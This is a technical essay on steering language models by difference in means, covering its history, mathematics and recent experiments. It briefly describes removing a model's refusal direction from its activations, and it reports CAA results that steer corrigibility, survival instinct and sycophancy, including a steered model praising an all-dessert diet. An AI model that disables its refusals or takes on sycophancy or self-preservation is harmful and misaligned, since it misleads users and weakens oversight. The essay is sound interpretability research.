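Ravfogel also worked on the theory of steering directly, in *Representation Surgery* (2024), with Shashwat Singh and others. The paper builds on LEACE, as Loftus and colleagues explain. It finds the smallest change, by average squared distance, that gives the vectors with one concept the same mean as the vectors with another, while leaving the second group alone. That change is to add the difference between the two means to every vector in the first group. Any change that matches the means must move the first group's vectors by that difference on average, and the average squared distance is smallest when all the moves are identical.

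Loftus and colleagues take this as theoretical support for the shift in ITI. The theorem supports the shift's direction more than its size, because it prescribes adding the difference exactly once, and only to vectors that have the unwanted concept. People who steer language models usually add it to every activation at the chosen positions, with a multiplier that they tune by trial and error. Turner and colleagues mostly searched multipliers between 3 and 20. With multipliers that large, the aim is no longer to make one group's mean match the other's.

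The dates also limit what erasure research could have contributed. LEACE appeared in June 2023, the same month as ITI and a month after the post about GPT-2-XL. The chain of authors connects the debiasing debate to steering, but here the explanation that came out of the debate was for a practice that others had already started.

### Who cites the 2016 paper?

Turner and colleagues credit the word analogies and do not cite the paper by Bolukbasi and colleagues, although a commenter on the May 2023 post suggested it as relevant early work on embedding arithmetic. The omission is some evidence that steering did not descend from word-embedding debiasing.

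Two other well-known papers cite the paper by Bolukbasi and colleagues, but not as the source of their method. *Representation Engineering* (Zou and colleagues, 2023) mentions it as evidence that word embeddings reflect gender bias in text. Arditi and colleagues (2024), who study the direction that controls whether a model refuses a request, list it among works which suggest that networks represent concepts as directions. They cite Belrose's post and Marks and Tegmark for the difference in means. They remove the refusal direction from the activations by the same projection that Bolukbasi and colleagues applied to *nurse*.

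*Shifting Perspectives* (Siddique, Khalid and colleagues, 2025) is the most surprising paper not to cite Bolukbasi and colleagues, because it is also about social bias. It steers language models away from stereotyped answers, and traces the history of steering vectors through Dathathri, Subramani, Turner and Zou. It computes its steering vector in the same way that Bolukbasi and colleagues computed the gender direction in 2016, as the first principal component of a set of differences, here between the activations for contrasting prompts. Siddique and colleagues took this method from Zou and colleagues, and note that averaging the differences would have a similar effect.

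The 2016 pairs differed in gender, but those used by Siddique and colleagues differ in attitude, with one prompt telling the model that it is very accepting and the other that it is very prejudiced. They therefore give a direction for prejudice that can be added or subtracted, rather than a gender direction to remove. Their claim to be the first to apply steering vectors to social biases depends on a narrow definition of steering, since Liang and colleagues had edited GPT-2's activations to reduce bias in 2021.

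### Descent, parallel invention or an older root

The common arithmetic may simply be older than all of these papers. In 1936 the statistician Ronald Fisher looked for the direction that best separates two groups of measurements, in his case of two species of iris. His method, linear discriminant analysis, finds the w for which

(w · d)² / (w · Σw)

is largest. Here d is again the difference in means, and Σ is the covariance matrix within the groups. The top of the fraction measures how far apart the groups are along w, and the bottom how widely each group is spread. The solution is any multiple of Σ⁻¹d.

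If the coordinates are uncorrelated and all have the same variance, Fisher's direction is the difference in means. Otherwise it gives less weight to the noisier coordinates. For example, if d is (1, 1) and the variances are 1 and 4, Fisher's direction is (1, 0.25), about 31 degrees away from d. LEACE uses both directions. It measures the vector x along Fisher's direction, using the factor d · Σ⁻¹(x − μ), and then moves x along d. (LEACE's Σ covers all the vectors together, but with two groups this gives the same direction.) One version of Marks and Tegmark's probe also multiplies the difference in means by Σ⁻¹, which makes it Fisher's method.

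This explains why researchers kept arriving at the same operation, since anyone who wants one direction between two groups of vectors will eventually subtract their averages. It is less convincing as history, because neither Turner and colleagues nor Siddique and colleagues cite Fisher. Steering also became interesting because researchers discovered that a network keeps working when someone adds such a vector in the middle of a computation, which Fisher's statistics do not predict.

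The work on sentence encoders, Liang and colleagues' edits to GPT-2, and concept erasure all descend directly from debiasing, and this is well documented. Judging by the documents, activation addition more likely shares a common ancestor with debiasing, since Bolukbasi and colleagues and Turner and colleagues both started from the word analogies of 2013. Turner and colleagues also drew on the smile vectors. Debiasing may have influenced activation addition as well, and the missing citations are only weak evidence against this, because people do not always cite ideas that are well known in their field. The comment about the 2016 paper suggests that at least one reader saw a connection that Turner and colleagues had not written down.

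## How does steering by difference in means work?

Researchers who steer a language model by difference in means usually go through five steps:

1. Write contrast pairs, in which one prompt has the wanted property and the other lacks it.
2. Run the model on every prompt and record the activation at a chosen layer and token position.
3. Average the activations on each side and subtract one average from the other. The result is the steering vector v.
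4. Try several layers and strengths on held-out examples, which played no part in computing v, and keep the best combination.
5. Let the model write, and edit its activations at that layer as it goes, either by adding a multiple of v or by removing their component along v.

A model generates one token at a time, and each token requires a pass through all the layers. In the last step of steering, a short piece of code called a hook changes the vector at the chosen layer before it goes to the next layer.

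The pairs matter most, because v contains everything that differs on average between the two sides. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) gives an example pair for steering a model from *treasury* to *bank*. In both prompts, the model has to guess a word from a list of clues, and both lists contain *money* and *finance*. One list also has *teller* and *account*, and the other has *bonds* and *reserve*. The shared clues should largely cancel in the subtraction, which leaves the difference between two closely related words.

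To test steering fairly, *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) fixes the direction, layer, position and strength before examining any test answers. It also repeats the test with random vectors of the same length as the steering vector, because a large enough push in any direction will change what a model writes.

Nearly every step has a counterpart in hard debiasing:

| Steering a language model | Hard debiasing in 2016 |
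|---|---|
| Write pairs of prompts | Choose pairs of words, such as *she* and *he* |
| Run the model and record activations | Look up the words in the table |
| Subtract the averages | Centre each pair and take the first principal component |
| Choose a layer, a strength and token positions | Choose which words should be neutral |
| Add v, or project it out, while the model writes | Project g out once (Neutralize) and rescale to length 1 |

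Hard debiasing requires no choice of layer or strength, because a table of word embeddings has no layers and the method removes the gender component entirely. It also has no counterpart to adding v, since Bolukbasi and colleagues wanted *nurse* to have no gender component, not a more male one. The projection formula is the same in both columns.

Even the difference between editing once and editing at every step can disappear. If a part of the network computes its output by multiplying its input by a matrix W, one can replace W with

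(I − v̂v̂ᵀ) W

where v̂ is v rescaled to length 1 and I is the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged. Every output of that part then lacks the component along v. Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), in *MidSteer*, point out that an edit of this kind adds nothing to the cost of running the model.

### One pair or many

Activation addition, the method of Turner and colleagues, uses a single pair of prompts. They pad the shorter prompt until both have the same number of tokens, then subtract one prompt's activations from the other's at each position. The "vector" is therefore a short sequence of vectors, which they add to the activations at the same number of consecutive positions in the new prompt. This also affects later tokens, because attention in each layer carries information forward from those positions. When they added the vector for "Love" minus "Hate", the model continued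 "I hate you because" with a declaration of love.

For a more systematic test, they subtracted the activations for a blank space from those for "weddings" and added the result at each layer of GPT-2-XL in turn. The vector already had an effect at the first layer, worked best at layer 6 and got weaker after that. At layer 6, more than 90% of the completions contained a word such as *bride* or *marry*, compared with about 2% without steering. This is fairly easy to achieve, because the vector is made from the word "weddings" and the test counts words related to weddings.

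Other properties are harder to capture with two prompts. Suppose that pair i gives the difference v + eᵢ, where v is the part that all pairs share and eᵢ is whatever else differs in that pair. The average over n pairs is then v plus the average of the eᵢ. If these errors are independent and have mean zero, the typical length of their average shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so a hundred pairs cut the noise to a tenth of what it is with one pair. Averaging does not shrink an error that all the pairs have in common.

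Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, used hundreds of prompt pairs for each vector. Their method, CAA, builds each pair from a multiple-choice question with two answers, one of which shows a certain behaviour. For example, one question is whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang. Both prompts contain the question and both options, and differ only in the final letter, A or B. The researchers record the activation at that letter, average the differences between paired prompts, and add the result at every position after the user's prompt.

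The letter itself is an error that all the pairs could share. Let a and b be what the letters A and B contribute to the activation. A pair in which A is the wanted answer contributes a − b to the average, and a pair in which B is the wanted answer contributes b − a. If A is the wanted answer in a share q of the pairs, the steering vector contains

(2q − 1)(a − b)

This is zero when q is 0.5. At q = 0.7, it is 0.4(a − b), and the vector would push the model towards the letter A regardless of the option's content. Balancing the groups fixes this, as White found for smiling faces.

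Panickssery and colleagues could always separate the activations by letter, but they could separate them by behaviour only from about a third of the way through the layers. This may explain why steering worked best around layer 13 of the Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters and around layers 14 and 15 of the one with 13 billion.

The table shows three of their seven behaviours in the larger model. Each number is the average probability that the model gave to the answer showing the behaviour, over 50 questions. (Corrigibility here means willingness to accept correction, and sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear.)

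| Behaviour | Subtract v | No steering | Add v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Survival instinct | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Sycophancy | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 |

Adding the sycophancy vector slightly lowered the score, although its effect could be obvious in free conversation. When asked about eating only dessert for every meal, the smaller model called it a great idea with twice the vector added and advised against it with twice the vector subtracted. Another of the seven behaviours was refusal, which later research has also linked to a single direction.

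These scores are probably a little too high, because Panickssery and colleagues compared the layers on the same 50 questions they used to measure the effect. The best of many layers will look better on those questions than on new ones. But the effect peaked at nearly the same layers for all the behaviours, which chance alone would not produce.

### Adding, removing and resetting

To see how the possible edits differ, suppose the activations with the concept average (3, 1) and those without it average (1, 0), so v = (2, 1). While writing, the model computes the activation h = (2, 2).

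Adding v to h gives (4, 3). Removing the component of h along v instead requires two dot products, h · v = 6 and v · v = 5. The component is 6/5 of v, or (2.4, 1.2), and subtracting it from h leaves (−0.4, 0.8).

A third edit removes the component and then puts back the one that the average example without the concept has. Writing μ₋ for that average, the formula is

h′ = h − [(h − μ₋) · v / ‖v‖²] v

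This edit is affine, meaning it combines a matrix multiplication with a constant shift. Here μ₋ · v = 2, so adding back 2/5 of v, or (0.8, 0.4), gives (0.4, 1.2).

The dot product with v shows where each result lies relative to the two groups. It is 7 for the average with the concept and 2 for the average without it.

| Edit | Result | Dot product with v |
|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 2) | 6 |
| Add v | (4, 3) | 11 |
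| Remove the component along v | (−0.4, 0.8) | 0 |
| Reset it to the value of μ₋ | (0.4, 1.2) | 2 |

Addition moves every activation by the same amount, wherever it started. The activation in this example was already close to the average with the concept. A multiplier of 0.2 would have moved it to that average, but it ends up well past it. Removal and resetting move each activation by a different amount, so that all of them end up with the same component along the direction. Repeating an addition doubles the shift, while repeating a removal or a reset has no further effect.

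The optimal shift in *Representation Surgery*, which adds v once to the activations without the concept, makes the averages of the two groups equal but doesn't change the spread of either group. If the dot products with v are 1 and 3 in the group without the concept and 3 and 11 in the other, adding v moves the 1 and 3 to 6 and 8. Both groups now average 7, but the values are still 2 apart in the first group and 8 apart in the second. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) shows that for groups with a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, the shift is the best way to turn one group into the other if their covariances are equal. Otherwise, one also has to stretch or squeeze the activations.

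### Why zero need not be neutral

In the example, removal overshoots because it lowers the dot product to 0, while the average activation without the concept has a dot product of 2. Removal even changes that average activation, from (1, 0) to (0.2, −0.4), although there was nothing to correct, whereas the reset leaves it unchanged.

Removal measures activations from the origin, which is a problem because the concept doesn't determine where the origin is. Suppose every activation in the example had an extra 10 in its first coordinate. The steering vector v would still be (2, 1), because the extra 10 cancels in the subtraction. But h would be (12, 2) and its dot product with v would be 26, so removal would subtract (10.4, 5.2) instead of (2.4, 1.2). The reset would subtract (1.6, 0.8) in both cases.

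Removal and resetting have the same effect on a linear classifier. Both give all the activations the same component along v, so the two groups end up with equal means. The choice does affect the rest of the network, which learned to work with activations whose dot products with v are mostly around 2 to 7. Later layers may treat a dot product of 0 as an unusually strong sign that the concept is absent.

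LEACE uses a middle value. Its formula first subtracts the mean of all the activations, so the component's average doesn't change. If the two groups are equally large, that mean is (2, 0.5), with a dot product of 4.5, and resetting h to this value gives (1.4, 1.7). Full LEACE also accounts for how the coordinates vary together. The right reference depends on the purpose. Someone who wants the model to act as if the concept were absent would choose the average of activations without the concept, while someone who wants to hide which group an example came from might prefer the overall mean.

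Bolukbasi and colleagues ran into the same problem in 2016, when they found *male* and *female* both on the female side of zero. Suppose the gender direction is (1, 0), *male* is at (0.1, 0.995) and *female* is at (0.3, 0.954). A neutral word that Neutralize has moved to (0, 1) has no gender component, but it is still closer to *male* (cosine 0.995) than to *female* (cosine 0.954).

Equalize solved this by moving the two gendered words to equal distances on either side of zero, which gives the neutral word a cosine of about 0.97 with both. Hard debiasing could therefore safely use zero as its neutral value. Someone steering a language model normally can't make zero neutral in this way. The later layers keep their weights, so the edit has to fit the values that are already normal for those layers.

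### What the difference in means guarantees

Belrose's argument from the previous section was that adding v raises the score of any linear classifier w · x + b that beats a constant guess. The post for EleutherAI calls such classifiers admissible. To apply the result to steering, one treats the later layers of the network as an unknown classifier, or reader, of the concept, which takes three assumptions:

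- the network reads the concept linearly at the layer in question;
- the reader is admissible for the researchers' labels;
- the loss that measures how good a guess is must be convex, and it must fall as the score rises for examples with the concept and rise with the score for the others.

The usual losses for training classifiers meet the last condition. The second condition can hold even if some labels are wrong. Someone who labels statements as true or false will mark some popular misconceptions as true, and the network may track something that only correlates with truth. The argument still holds as long as the network's own reader predicts the flawed labels better than a constant guess does.

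Any direction other than the difference in means lowers the score of some admissible reader, as the previous section showed. In the example, the two averages differ most in the first coordinate, but adding (1, 0) can still lower a reader's score. The reader with w = (−0.4, 1) scores the average with the concept −0.2 and the average without it −0.4, so it ranks them correctly. Adding (1, 0) lowers its score by 0.4, while adding v raises it by 0.2. By Belrose's theorem, the difference in means has the best worst case among all directions of length 1.

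However, the worst-case effect can be very small. If w is (1, −1.9), adding v raises the score by only 0.1, while a step of the same length along w would raise it by about 4.8. For a reader almost at a right angle to v, the score would hardly change. The theorem guarantees the sign of the effect but not a useful size, so a worst-case optimal vector may still barely work.

The theorem guarantees side effects as well as the intended effect, because it applies to every property that can linearly predict the label. In White's unbalanced photographs, for example, a linear reader of gender could predict who was smiling better than a constant guess. That makes it admissible for the label "smiling", so adding the smile vector must also raise the gender score. The only protection is better contrast pairs, which make the other properties useless for predicting the label.

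Finally, the computation after the chosen layer isn't linear, so the result doesn't hold at every strength. Panickssery and colleagues found that large multipliers made the text worse.

### When removal is the smallest change

Belrose's argument covers addition, and Gaintseva and colleagues prove a matching result for removal in MidSteer. They show that projecting out the difference in means is a special case of LEACE, the smallest edit that hides a concept from every linear classifier. This holds when the activations have a mean of zero and an identity covariance matrix, so that all coordinates vary equally and none correlates with another.

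Under this condition, μ and Σ drop out of the LEACE formula given earlier, leaving plain direction removal. The formula also shows that it is enough for the mean to have no component along v and for variation along v to be uncorrelated with variation at right angles to it. Activations in a real model may not meet even this weaker condition. The theorem therefore explains what direction removal approximates, but it does not guarantee that the approximation is close.

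The paper is mainly about switching, where the model should replace one concept with another. The standard method subtracts the component along v twice, which reflects the activation through zero. This would move the example activation h to (−2.8, −0.4), with a dot product of −6, far from both groups. Reflecting through the overall mean of (2, 0.5) instead gives (0.8, 1.4), with a dot product of 3. A version of LEACE that Gaintseva and colleagues call LEACE-Switch centres the reflection this way.

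A reflection sends both groups across, though, and someone who wants to turn horses into motorcycles may not want to turn motorcycles into horses. MidSteer works in one direction only. Let a be the covariance of the activations with the label "horse", which is proportional to the difference in means between activations with and without horses, and let b be the same for "motorcycle". With a mean of zero and an identity covariance matrix, the formula simplifies to

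x′ = x + (x · a / ‖a‖²)(b − a)

The edit removes an activation's component along a and adds the same multiple of b. An activation with no component along a does not change.

Gaintseva and colleagues tried this on SDXL, an image generator, and scored how well the pictures matched the word *motorcycle*:

| Edit | Prompts about horses | Prompts about motorcycles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1 | 70.7 |
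| Reflection through zero | 69.5 | 52.9 |
| LEACE-Switch | 68.8 | 53.3 |
| MidSteer | 68.7 | 70.7 |

All three edits turned horses into motorcycles, and only MidSteer left the motorcycles alone, as the formulas predict.

In a language test, the researchers tried to switch Llama 2 from toxicity to helpfulness. MidSteer lowered the average toxicity score from 0.371 to 0.281, but the helpfulness score stayed at 0.117. The standard method at the same strength setting did not reduce toxicity, and it cut the score for expressing four unrelated concepts from 8.46 to 3.11. The paper defines the standard method as subtracting a multiple of the activation's own component along the steering direction. At a strength of 5, this reverses the component and makes it four times as large. The comparison is therefore evidence against an extreme reflection, but it doesn't show how well adding a fixed vector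 would have worked.

### A case in nineteen languages

*Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (Kirtane and Huang, 2026) applies the full procedure to prompts that contain a few solved examples followed by a question, a common way to use a model. Good examples are easy to find in English, but the question may be in another language, such as Swahili, and the model then has to apply what it learned from the English examples in that language. Kirtane and Huang tried to make this easier by shifting the activations of the English examples towards the language of the question.

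Each of their contrast pairs was two prompts with the same six questions and answers, one in English and one in the other language. They averaged the activations over all the tokens of each prompt, then averaged the differences between the two languages. For MGSM, a set of math word problems, they split the 250 questions per language into 83 to compute the vector, 83 to choose the settings and 84 for the test.

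The search covered six layers, four strengths and four choices of token positions, or 96 combinations for every language. If nothing beat the unsteered model on the 83 validation questions, they left the model unsteered, as happened with Japanese. These are the average scores for Llama 3.1, in the version with 8 billion parameters:

| Test | Languages | English examples | With steering | Examples in the question's language |
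|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGSM (mathematics) | 12 | 61.0% | 65.9% | 68.2% |
| XNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 14 | 61.4% | 64.3% | 65.0% |
| MSVAMP (arithmetic) | 9 | 65.8% | 68.6% | 70.1% |

On MGSM, accuracy rose from 56.0% to 65.5% in Swahili and from 66.7% to 75.0% in German, but fell from 77.4% to 76.2% in Spanish. With 84 test questions, each answer counts for 1.2 points, so Swahili gained eight correct answers and Spanish lost one. Results for a single language are therefore weak evidence, but the average gain is more reliable. It was 5.3 points over three runs with different examples, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.0 to 7.8. Translating the English examples with the same model worked about as well, at 66.1%, but used an average of 324 extra tokens per question.

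Kirtane and Huang report that they chose the token positions using the validation questions. Yet in all twelve languages, the main MGSM score equals the best *test* score among the four positions. Several of these are ties, but a choice based on 83 other questions would not normally match the best test score every time. If the test scores influenced the choice, the gain is somewhat too large. Steering only the tokens of the English examples, in every language, gave 64.8%. Using one layer and one strength for all languages as well gave 63.0%, still 2 points above the unsteered model.

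Random vectors with the same length as the real ones, put through the same selection, reached 62.4%. About 1.4 of the 4.9 points therefore came from trying many settings or from changing the activations at all, and the other 3.4 depended on the vectors' direction. A further check used a different set of mathematical problems both to compute the vectors and to choose the settings. In the nine languages shared by both sets, this raised the MGSM score from 63.5% to 65.9%, compared with 67.9% for vectors from MGSM itself.

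Kirtane and Huang also swapped vectors between languages, using cosine similarity to find each language's nearest and farthest neighbours. The nearest language's vector gave 63.6% on average and the farthest language's vector gave 62.1%, about the same as a random vector. The vectors for Catalan and Galician, two closely related languages, had a cosine similarity of 0.973 when computed from general text. Galician scored 71.4% with the Catalan vector, 73.8% with its own vector and 64.3% without a vector.

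Steering did not make the answers noticeably odd. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, and the unsteered model's perplexity was only 0.9% higher on average for the steered answers than for its own.

Most studies record activations only at the last token. When Kirtane and Huang did this, the steered model averaged 59.9% on MGSM, lower than the unsteered model. They suggest that information about a text's language is spread over all its tokens, and that the last one may be a punctuation mark that carries little of it. In CAA, by contrast, the two prompts differ only in their final letter, so only the activations at that letter can differ.

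## What changes in a deep residual stream?

Bolukbasi and colleagues had to edit the vector for *nurse* only once, but a language model computes a new vector for the word in every sentence and updates it at every layer. GPT-2-XL has 48 layers, so a text of 100 tokens produces 4,800 activation vectors in the residual stream. Editing one of them also changes the input to the layers that follow.

The running sum in the first section showed only what each layer adds. To see how an edit spreads, one also needs what each layer reads. At one token position, layer l computes

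aₗ = Attentionₗ(Norm(hₗ₋₁))

mₗ = MLPₗ(Norm(hₗ₋₁ + aₗ))

hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + aₗ + mₗ

(The attention part also reads the activations at earlier positions.) The Llama and Qwen models that Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) studied in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* have this design. Norm stands for normalisation, which gives every vector a standard size before a layer reads it. In a common version,

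Norm(h) = γ ⊙ (√n h / ‖h‖)

where n is the number of coordinates, and ⊙ means that each coordinate gets multiplied by its own learned number from the list γ. The length of h cancels out, so only its direction reaches the layer.

### The same push turns a longer vector less

An edit therefore affects the next layer only by turning the stream. If the push v is perpendicular to h, it turns h by

angle = arctan(‖v‖ / ‖h‖)

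Adding a perpendicular vector of length 10 turns a vector h by 11.3 degrees if h has length 50, but by only 1.1 degrees if h has length 500. Turning the longer vector by 11.3 degrees requires adding a vector of length 100. Adding a vector in the same direction as h doesn't turn h but makes it longer, so later additions turn it slightly less.

The stream usually gets longer with depth. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives a simple reason. If every layer adds an independent random vector of length 1, these vectors are nearly perpendicular in a space with many dimensions. Their squared lengths therefore add up, and the stream has a length of about √L after L layers. After 100 layers, a new contribution of length 1 turns the stream by only 5.7 degrees.

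The residual stream of a trained model can grow faster than the √L rule predicts. In *Residual Stream Norms Grow Exponentially over the Forward Pass*, StefanHex and TurnTrout (2023) found that the norm of GPT-2-XL's stream grows by about 4.5% per layer from layer 5 to layer 41. This is nearly a fivefold increase, compared with less than threefold under the rule. They favour the explanation that layers overshadow old content by writing something larger, which is easier than cancelling it because normalisation hides its original scale. The attention weights grow at about the same rate as the attention outputs, which suggests that the growth is built into the weights. But the stream shrank with depth in some of the other models they tried.

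Csordás and colleagues measured each layer's contribution relative to the stream in Llama 3.1 70B on ten math problems. The contribution was fairly steady in the first half of the model, dropped sharply around the middle and rose again only in the last few layers. Some researchers now design networks to avoid this problem. The network in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) keeps the stream's direction on a sphere of fixed radius and tracks its length separately.

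A steering strength chosen at one layer may therefore be too weak or too strong at another. An ordinary difference in means partly corrects for this, because it doubles in length when all the activations do. Rescaling the vector to length 1 removes this correction. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, restore it by multiplying each rescaled vector by the standard deviation of the activations along it. If that standard deviation is 4 at one layer and 40 at another, a strength of 1 gives pushes of length 4 and 40.

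Removing a direction doesn't have this problem with scale. If h has a cosine of 0.2 with the direction, removing the component along it turns h by arcsin(0.2), or 11.5 degrees, whether h has length 50 or 500. The next normalisation then restores the lost length, much as Bolukbasi and colleagues rescaled each word vector to length 1 after Neutralize.

### A shared offset inflates cosines

Activations in many models lie to one side of the origin, so they all contain roughly the same large vector b. This makes them look alike. Suppose two activations are b + u and b + w, where b has length 3, u and w have length 1, and all three vectors are perpendicular. The cosine is

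cos(b + u, b + w) = ‖b‖² / (‖b‖² + 1) = 9/10

Even if w is exactly −u, the cosine is still 0.8. After one subtracts b, the two cosines are 0 and −1.

Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, averaged the cosines between pairs of activations from ordinary text. The averages showed a clear offset in GPT-2 and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, and a much smaller offset in Llama 2. Word embeddings have an offset too. Mu and Viswanath (2018) removed this offset from word2vec and GloVe vectors by subtracting the mean, then projected out the dominant directions that remained, which improved the vectors.

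Mean-centring applies the first of those two steps to activations. Jorgensen and colleagues write an activation from text with a wanted property as

xᵢ = αᵢ f + b + vᵢ

where f is the direction of the property, αᵢ is its strength in this example and vᵢ is everything else. If the vᵢ average out to zero, the mean of many such activations is close to αf + b, where α is the average strength. The mean over ordinary training text is close to b, so subtracting it leaves a multiple of f.

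The result is closely related to a difference in means. Suppose a share p of the training text has the property. If μ_A is the average with it and μ_B the average without it, then

μ_A − [p μ_A + (1 − p) μ_B] = (1 − p)(μ_A − μ_B)

Mean-centring gives the same direction as the difference in means between text with the property and all other text. It is useful when examples of the opposite would be hard to write, as with fantasy stories, because it doesn't need them.

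A difference in means between two chosen groups is already free of the offset, as the previous section showed. *Understanding Counterbalanced Subtractions for Better Activation Additions*, an earlier post by ojorgensen (2023), makes this point about the vector for "Love" minus "Hate", in which the offset cancels and the direction toward more love and less hate remains.

Without any subtraction, the offset can obscure the property. Jorgensen and colleagues averaged GPT-2-XL's activations over 200 stories in each of three genres, then found the tokens whose output vectors had the largest dot products with each average. At layer 29, the top five were the same for fantasy, science fiction and sports: *unthinkable*, *enormous*, *massive*, *immense* and *fateful*. After centring, the fantasy list began with *enchanted* and *mystical*, the science fiction list included *interstellar*, and the sports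 list included *victorious*.

The result also depends on which average is subtracted. ojorgensen replaced the average of ordinary text with the average of stories in several genres, and subtracted that from the average of sports stories. The top tokens then included *applause*, *spectators* and *scoreboard*, which relate more to sport itself and less to stories about it.

Centring also improved steering. Jorgensen and colleagues averaged activations from prompts that showed a task by example, such as naming a country's capital, and added the result to GPT-J's activations while it answered new questions without examples. Across six tasks, centred vectors gave 45.7% correct answers at layer 15, compared with 29.2% for uncentred ones. Most of the gain came from two tasks, capitals and translation into French. Centring didn't help at every layer, and the size of the offset didn't predict where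 it would help.

The layer update suggests why an uncentred vector works badly. If the stream is b + u, adding c times b gives (1 + c)b + u. After normalisation, u is smaller relative to b. With c = 1, its relative size is halved, so the edit mostly weakens whatever was specific to the text.

Nobody knows for certain why models have an offset. ojorgensen guesses that it lets them represent the strength of a feature despite normalisation. For a feature vector f, normalisation makes 0.5f and 5f identical because they have the same direction. Adding an offset b that is perpendicular to f and has the same length keeps them distinct after normalisation, because b + 0.5f is 26.6 degrees from b and b + 5f is 78.7 degrees from b.

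### A few coordinates can dominate

The coordinates of trained models turn out to be special, although Elhage and colleagues saw no particular reason for concepts to have their own coordinates. A later post on the Transformer Circuits Thread measured the coordinates' kurtosis, which is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the squared variance. It is 3 for a bell-shaped distribution and larger when a few values are extreme. The coordinates of real activations were far from bell-shaped, but after a random rotation the kurtosis was almost exactly 3. *LayerRoPE* (2026) cites a finding that the learned gains γ contain large values at the same coordinates in every layer.

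One such coordinate can account for much of the cosine similarity between two vectors. Suppose each vector has 1,000 coordinates. The first 999 are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, and the last is 30 in both vectors. The dot product is about 900 and each squared length is about 1,899, so the cosine is about 0.47. Without the last coordinate, it would be close to zero.

Mean-centring removes this effect completely if the coordinate is 30 in every activation. If it is 20 in half of them and 40 in the others, centring leaves −10 or 10. Two vectors then have a cosine of about 0.09 if their leftover values match and about −0.09 if they are opposite. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation can reduce this further, as can projecting out the dominant directions, which Mu and Viswanath did for words.

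### Later layers react to the edit

If someone adds v to the stream after layer q, the stream after a later layer l is not simply hₗ + v. It is

h′ₗ = hₗ + v + (the changes in a and m from layer q + 1 to layer l)

*How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* stresses that these changes have no simple relation to v, because normalisation and the MLPs are non-linear. For example, suppose a unit inside an MLP outputs z if z is positive and 0 otherwise, and z starts at −2. Raising z by 1 or 2 leaves the output at 0, but raising it by 3 gives an output of 1. The addition in the layer update therefore does not guarantee that steering will work, and experiments are the only way to find out whether it does.

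Edits in the first half of a model probably cause more of these changes than edits in the second. Csordás and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 twice on the same prompt, the second time leaving out one layer's contribution. Leaving out a layer in the first half greatly changed what later layers added, while leaving out one in the second half changed it much less. Leaving out a late layer still affected the prediction at the current position but hardly affected the computation at later positions.

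They also took the cosine between each layer's contribution and the stream. A negative cosine means that the layer cancels some of what is already there. This was the pattern over much of the first half, before it switched around the middle and layers began to reinforce the stream. An added vector could shrink in the same way. If every layer cancelled 10% of it, 35% would be left after ten layers. (The average doesn't show which features the layers cancel, so a particular steering vector might escape this.)

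Later layers can also restore what was removed. Suppose someone removes gender from the activation at *nurse* after layer 10, and *she* appears earlier in the sentence. Attention in layer 11 can still read gender at *she* and write it back at *nurse*. Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair. Gender also survived hard debiasing, in the positions of neighbouring words, but finding it took a new classifier. In a language model, the later layers may already contain something that can detect the gender information that remains.

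Removing a direction at every layer and position, as Arditi and colleagues did with refusal, prevents this kind of recovery along the direction itself. Kocielnik and colleagues compared this kind of removal with a milder edit. They steered four models to take more or less risk, then measured their behaviour in two gambling games and their answers to two questionnaires. The milder edit removed from the steering vector whatever it shared with other vectors that affect the same outcome, and steered with what was left. The stronger edit removed those shared directions from the activations at every layer. The percentages show how much of the original steering effect remained.

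| Source of the steering vector | Outcome | Removed from the vector | Removed at every layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to take risks in the game | behaviour | 92% | 61% |
| The model's own choices in the game | behaviour | 92% | 40% |
| Descriptions of a risk-taker | questionnaires | 72% | 38% |
| Broad personality profiles | questionnaires | 76% | 32% |

The gap between the last two columns suggests that later layers turn the added vector into components along new directions. But removal at every layer may also damage the model's ability to answer. When Kocielnik and colleagues removed twelve directions for things like wording, quantities and answer format from the activations, steering stopped affecting the questionnaire answers, but the unsteered answers changed too. Removing twelve random directions left steering's effect intact.

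Other evidence of downstream reactions comes from sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a combination of a few directions, called features, from a large learned set. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering*, strengthened one feature at a time and recorded which others rose most in the same layer and later ones. The pattern was much the same with 10 examples as with 200.

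Neither experiment measures self-repair directly. Measuring it would require removing a direction at a single layer and checking how much of the concept has returned a few layers later. The result would also depend on which direction was used for that check, because the concept may have a different direction by then.

### Does a direction stay the same from layer to layer?

To judge how similar two directions are, one needs to know what cosine to expect by chance. Take two random vectors of length 1 in n dimensions, and choose the axes so that the first vector lies along the first axis. The cosine is then the first coordinate of the second vector. The squares of its n coordinates add up to 1, and no coordinate has a special role, so each square is 1/n on average. The cosine therefore has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of

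1/√n

The cosine between two random vectors has a standard deviation of 0.016 to 0.020 in the models used in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Nguyen, Cox and colleagues, 2026), which have 2,560 to 4,096 dimensions. This baseline is low because it assumes that every direction is equally likely. If activations varied along only about 100 directions, the standard deviation for unrelated vectors would be 0.1.

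Kocielnik and colleagues compared each of their steering vectors across layers. The average absolute cosine was about 0.5 for versions two layers apart and near chance for versions eight layers apart. This happened in all four models, which had 28 to 34 layers.

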